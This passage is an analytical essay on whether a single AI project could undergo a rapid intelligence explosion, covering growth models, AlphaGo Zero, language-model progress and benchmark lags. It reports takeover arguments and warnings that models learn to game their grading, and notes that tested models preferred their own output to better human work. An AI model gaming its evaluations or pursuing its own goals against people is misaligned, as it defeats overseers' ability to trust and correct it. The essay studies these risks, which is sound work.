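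The software explosion takes months even in the fastest of Forethought's three scenarios. For it to take weeks, a project would have to greatly shorten training or rely on changes to an already trained model, some of which take only days. Those changes do improve the model, but Forethought expects them to reach diminishing returns.

Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world uses the same kind of equation as the toy case and meets the same obstacle. A country with a quarter of world output cannot pull away if the other three-quarters trade with one another, because together they act as a larger economy that grows faster. The country, or a bloc it belongs to, would first have to pass half of world output. It would also have to stop its technology from leaking, and the essay treats this leakage as the strongest objection. American AI companies would earn most by putting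 their systems to work in places like German factories, and the new robots would then be made in Germany. The essay concludes that the leading country likely could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. A single company could more easily refuse to sell its systems abroad, since it is better coordinated than a country.

How fast technology leaks also depends on who copies it. If rivals have AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying may speed up along with invention. If they have only human engineers taking apart the leader's products, each product may be obsolete before they understand it. Hanson's premise that feedback works nearly as strongly outside the project as inside it depends on the outsiders having comparable AI.

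Curves like the leader's in the toy case rise to a vertical asymptote, a moment at which the model gives infinite ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this is harder to get than recent models imply, because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, improvement comes in rounds, with each AI helping to build its successor. Each round adds only a finite amount of ability, so infinite ability would take infinitely many rounds. These fit into a finite time only if the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year, whereas rounds of a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, have a total that grows without limit.

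Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each generation of AI takes can shrink to zero, since training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. He expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, as AI replaces human work and generations get shorter. Once they can get no shorter, each generation might multiply ability by a constant factor. Growth would then be exponential again, though faster than when humans did the work, and the ratio between the leader's ability and its rivals' would stop growing.

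Removing the asymptote helps Hanson only to a limited extent, because it delays the runaway lead without preventing it, so long as the projects do not share. If the toy case runs in rounds of 0.1 time units, each adding 0.1 × x² to a project's ability x, the leader reaches about 6.1 and its rival 4.0 at t = 1, when the continuous equation sends the leader to infinity. The gap keeps growing, and by t = 1.5 the leader is about 68 times as capable as its rival.

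*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also warns that slower growth is not necessarily safe. If AI made research only ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and a rival six months behind would be behind by what used to take five years.

### A new kind of AI from a small group

In Forethought's account of a software explosion, whoever has the most AI chips and the best algorithms wins, so it is hard to see how a tiny project could. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks one still could. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to superintelligence, and that a much more powerful kind of AI remains to be discovered. He cites the human brain as evidence that such AI is possible, because the brain's learning methods let people invent science and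 technology that evolution never prepared them for. If those methods have a fairly simple core, a small group might find it and run it on far less hardware than the leading companies now use.

Byrnes also explains why others might get little warning. Language models were useful early because they imitate what people write. A system that had to work things out for itself would lack that advantage, and might look unimpressive until it was close to overtaking people. Its abilities could then jump suddenly even without recursive self-improvement.

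This reply addresses the weakest point in Hanson's argument. A superintelligence may need thousands of good modules, but its makers need not build them one by one if a learning method can produce them. Such a method would also give a small project the private advantage it needs in the toy case. But the reply depends on a discovery that has yet to be made, and Hanson can say that he has heard such hopes for new architectures before. Any group that made the discovery would also face rivals with capable AI of the existing kind, which could help them work out what the group had done.

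Yudkowsky no longer rests the case for catastrophe on foom. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers train modern AI systems without understanding what results and cannot reliably give them the intended goals. They conclude that if such systems become much more capable than people, the systems will pursue goals of their own and people will not survive. On their view, this can happen whether AI improves over weeks or years. Yudkowsky had already written in 2013 that if many AIs rose together, people would tend to be left out of the bargains the AIs made with one another, unless some of the AIs specifically wanted to help. To answer this version of the case, Hanson would have to show both that growth will be gradual and widely spread and that people can be safe among many AIs that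 outperform them.

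## What AI systems have shown

Later AI systems could support or undermine several of the claims in Hanson's essay. He held that broad ability needs thousands of good parts, that architecture matters little, that cheaper hardware drives most software progress, and that one project cannot innovate much faster than everybody else. Both sides argued over AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in October 2017.

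### AlphaGo Zero

The earlier AlphaGo had one neural network to predict good moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero has a single network that does both, and it learned only by playing against itself, without any human games. At each turn, a search procedure looks ahead from the moves the network rates highly and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then pushes the network towards that move, so the next search starts from better guesses. After three days the program was superhuman, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo.

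In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge is the obstacle to rapid gains, yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go theory and played better as a result. DeepMind had also pulled ahead without relying on a market of specialized components. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any professional. No program had redesigned itself in that time, so he concluded that something like foom can happen without self-improvement.

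Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and he had never claimed that all of them had already been found. Most problems, he argued, still require complicated combinations of simple tools, and the details of those combinations matter more than the architecture. The team with the last tool could foom only if a few obvious combinations were enough to do nearly every job in the economy. Hanson thought they would not be, though he acknowledged that neither view was easy to refute.

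Hanson had the stronger argument about breadth in this exchange. As a commenter pointed out, the method needs a program that can take in the whole state of the game and choose from a limited list of moves, and few jobs are like that. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But Hanson also said that the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad would count for more as evidence. In 2017, the human brain was arguably the only such system. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if AI systems kept gaining ability over a long period without becoming more complex.

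### Language models and the 2023 scoring

Large language models learn by predicting text and can then program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. They are much closer than a Go program to the broad systems Hanson had in mind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, used them and other recent systems to score the predictions in the 2013 debate book. In each case, it compared how surprising the outcome would have been to someone who held Hanson's view and to someone who held Yudkowsky's.

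| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a huge hand-written database of facts a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or ems? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
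| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can AI do without human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| How many new insights does human-level AI need? | About ten or fewer | Many, mostly small | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

The post puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but its rows are not equally relevant to a local explosion. The most relevant row is sharing, where designs have converged as Hanson expected. Most leading systems now use the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text.

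Several commenters believed the opposite of what the post claimed about sharing learned content. Developers mostly train each new model from scratch. They can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but generally only if the networks started from the same point and shared their early training. Yudkowsky was therefore partly right that one AI's knowledge is hard to transplant into another, but Hanson's argument does not need transplants. Hobbyists were already using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to write training text for smaller open models, and a rival can copy a published method without using anyone's weights.

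Cyc, the database in the first row, is Hanson's clearest miss. Its makers entered millions of facts about the world by hand, hoping that a machine with enough knowledge could begin to learn for itself. Hanson admired the project because it emphasized content over architecture. Modern language models do not rely on it. One commenter went further and argued that, on a fair reading of Hanson's view, deep learning should not have worked at all, because each skill should have needed its own engineering.

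Yudkowsky has argued that this evidence supports his side. He later said that Hanson's view left no room for a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued for. The 2023 post reports finding no clear prediction in the debate book that simple designs would generalize widely. Deep learning surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky has also conceded that it "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson.

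Human knowledge turned out to be important in a way that neither of them described. Language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Building them still takes detailed work. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 contributors for the data, which is more than for the architecture but fewer than for the computing infrastructure. But nobody on such a team builds separate modules for chemistry and contract law, because the model learns both in a single training process.

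The number of modules in a system therefore no longer shows how much innovation a project needs, which weakens Hanson's case against small projects. A project does need a great deal of text and computing power, though most of the text is also available to its rivals.

Hanson also expected much slower progress than has occurred. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in 2017 he repeated the estimate, explaining that it came from past rates of progress averaged over all fields. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called the model "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence that is much better at some things than at others. Hanson's mistake does not refute his doubt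 about foom, because how fast the AI transition happens is a separate question from how widely it is shared. But he based the estimate on the same picture of skills arriving one at a time, so the mistake makes that picture less credible.

### Hardware and algorithms

The start of the deep-learning boom fits Hanson's claim that good ideas mostly can't be put to use until hardware is cheap enough. Neural networks were an old idea when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, made them famous in 2012. Its developers wrote it to run on graphics processors, which let them train a far larger network than before in about a week. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used for machine-learning runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky had guessed during the debate that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one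 from 1996.

A commenter on the post imagined sending modern technology back to 2008. Researchers given modern chips might eventually invent the transformer, but those given the paper that introduced it would get a long way with the machines they had, or build better ones once they knew what to run on them. In recent measurements, algorithms have a larger role than the 2023 post gave them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can match last year's result with a sixth of the computing power. That is faster than the hardware boom, whose pace is a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities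 in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

This doesn't favor a lone genius with a desktop, because finding better algorithms also depends on computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers discover which algorithms work by training models with them, and an idea that succeeds in a small model may fail in a large one. More hardware therefore leads to more discoveries, even when the discoveries account for most of the visible gain.

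The result partly supports Hanson. Anyone can buy chips, but a laboratory can keep the algorithms it finds in its own experiments secret for a while. A project that cannot afford the experiments, though, will not find many such algorithms. The evidence favors progress led by a handful of rich developers, which is more concentrated than Hanson describes but still very far from progress led by a tiny team.

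### How far ahead the leaders are

There are now good measurements of how quickly other laboratories catch up with a leader. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at models whose weights anyone can download. For each one, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. The table gives some of these lags.

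| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 points, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. That figure overstates the delay, because Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since October 23, 52 days after the earlier Claude model reached that score.

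Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

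The largest laboratories are even closer to one another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. In October, Willison (2026) quoted another index in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On that index, those two models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, Kimi scored 55, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

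This is what Hanson's view of diffusion predicts. Laboratories hire from one another, buy similar chips and use similar designs, and none of them has kept a public lead of even a year. But the companies in these rankings spend billions of dollars and serve customers all over the world, and no small team of the kind Hanson had in mind is near the top of any ranking. That supports Hanson's doubt about small projects but doesn't show how far one of these large companies could get.

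Public rankings also leave out models that nobody outside a laboratory can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Hanson's imaginary UberTool would not have appeared in a ranking until it was too late. If every laboratory holds back its best model for about the same length of time, the true gaps may resemble the public ones. A laboratory that had stopped selling its models would be the exception, and that case matters most for foom.

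### AI that does AI research

Close competition up to now is also only limited evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he thinks the years before an AI reaches the threshold for foom could be quite ordinary. The better test is how much AI contributes to its own improvement. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems are taking over more of the work of building their successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

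In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one such ability, the judgment to choose good experiments. They gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed each experiment and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that differences in coding skill would not decide the result. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard. AI models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models were about a quarter as efficient as the experts when the trend began.

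Models looked less capable when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, which require a model to gather context and use tools. Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 82 percent, while the new GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65.

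None of the six models in the November test met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research, the six models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a system meant to judge its own improvements.

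The two results are compatible because *TasteVal* covers a step that AI companies repeat constantly and can check with a measurement, while Epoch AI's tasks include much work that nobody can score automatically. An AI can be better than the experts at choosing experiments while people still decide which questions are worth asking. The work left to people then limits how much faster the whole project goes, as in the growth models. A 2.3-fold saving in experimental computing power also doesn't make research 2.3 times as fast, because experiments are only part of research.

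In one earlier case, Anthropic had already built a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The company's own capability index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Opus 4.7 scored one point above that trend, which is within the normal error. If Mythos sped up the work on Opus 4.7, the effect was too small to see. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 may have been too far along to benefit, but feedback inside a project should eventually show up in cases like this.

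A doubling every three months is sixty times as fast as Hanson's figure for the world economy, but it is still slow for foom. If ability doubles at that rate, a project three months ahead of its rival is twice as capable. For the same lead to give it a 1,000-fold advantage, its ability would have to double about every nine days.

Anthropic also sells access to Opus 5.5, so any company with enough chips, including a competitor, can use it to choose experiments. Hanson described this situation, in which feedback works nearly as strongly outside a project as inside it. It would end if a laboratory gave up the sales and kept its best research models to itself for long enough.

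### What Hanson and Christiano say now

Hanson still has doubts. *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022) points out that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a thing before thinking about how to control it. He writes that in the year 1000, nobody could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. That was a fair reason to wait while powerful AI was hypothetical, but it is a weaker one in 2026 because there are now concrete examples to study, though none is a superintelligence that rules the world.

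Hanson doubts foom but has never promised that people will stay in charge. In the later interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the interviewer reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and the earth's rulers to be quite unlike us. The 2023 scoring put his estimate of the chance of AI doom below 1 percent. A commenter objected that Hanson had elsewhere given about 30 percent for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Both figures can be accurate only if Hanson does not count every such extinction as doom, and the difference between them is large for anyone who does.

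Christiano, who in 2014 shared much of Hanson's skepticism about small groups, has become more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This concern does not depend on a small project outgrowing the world, because several evenly matched companies that train their models this way could all end up with models that behave badly.
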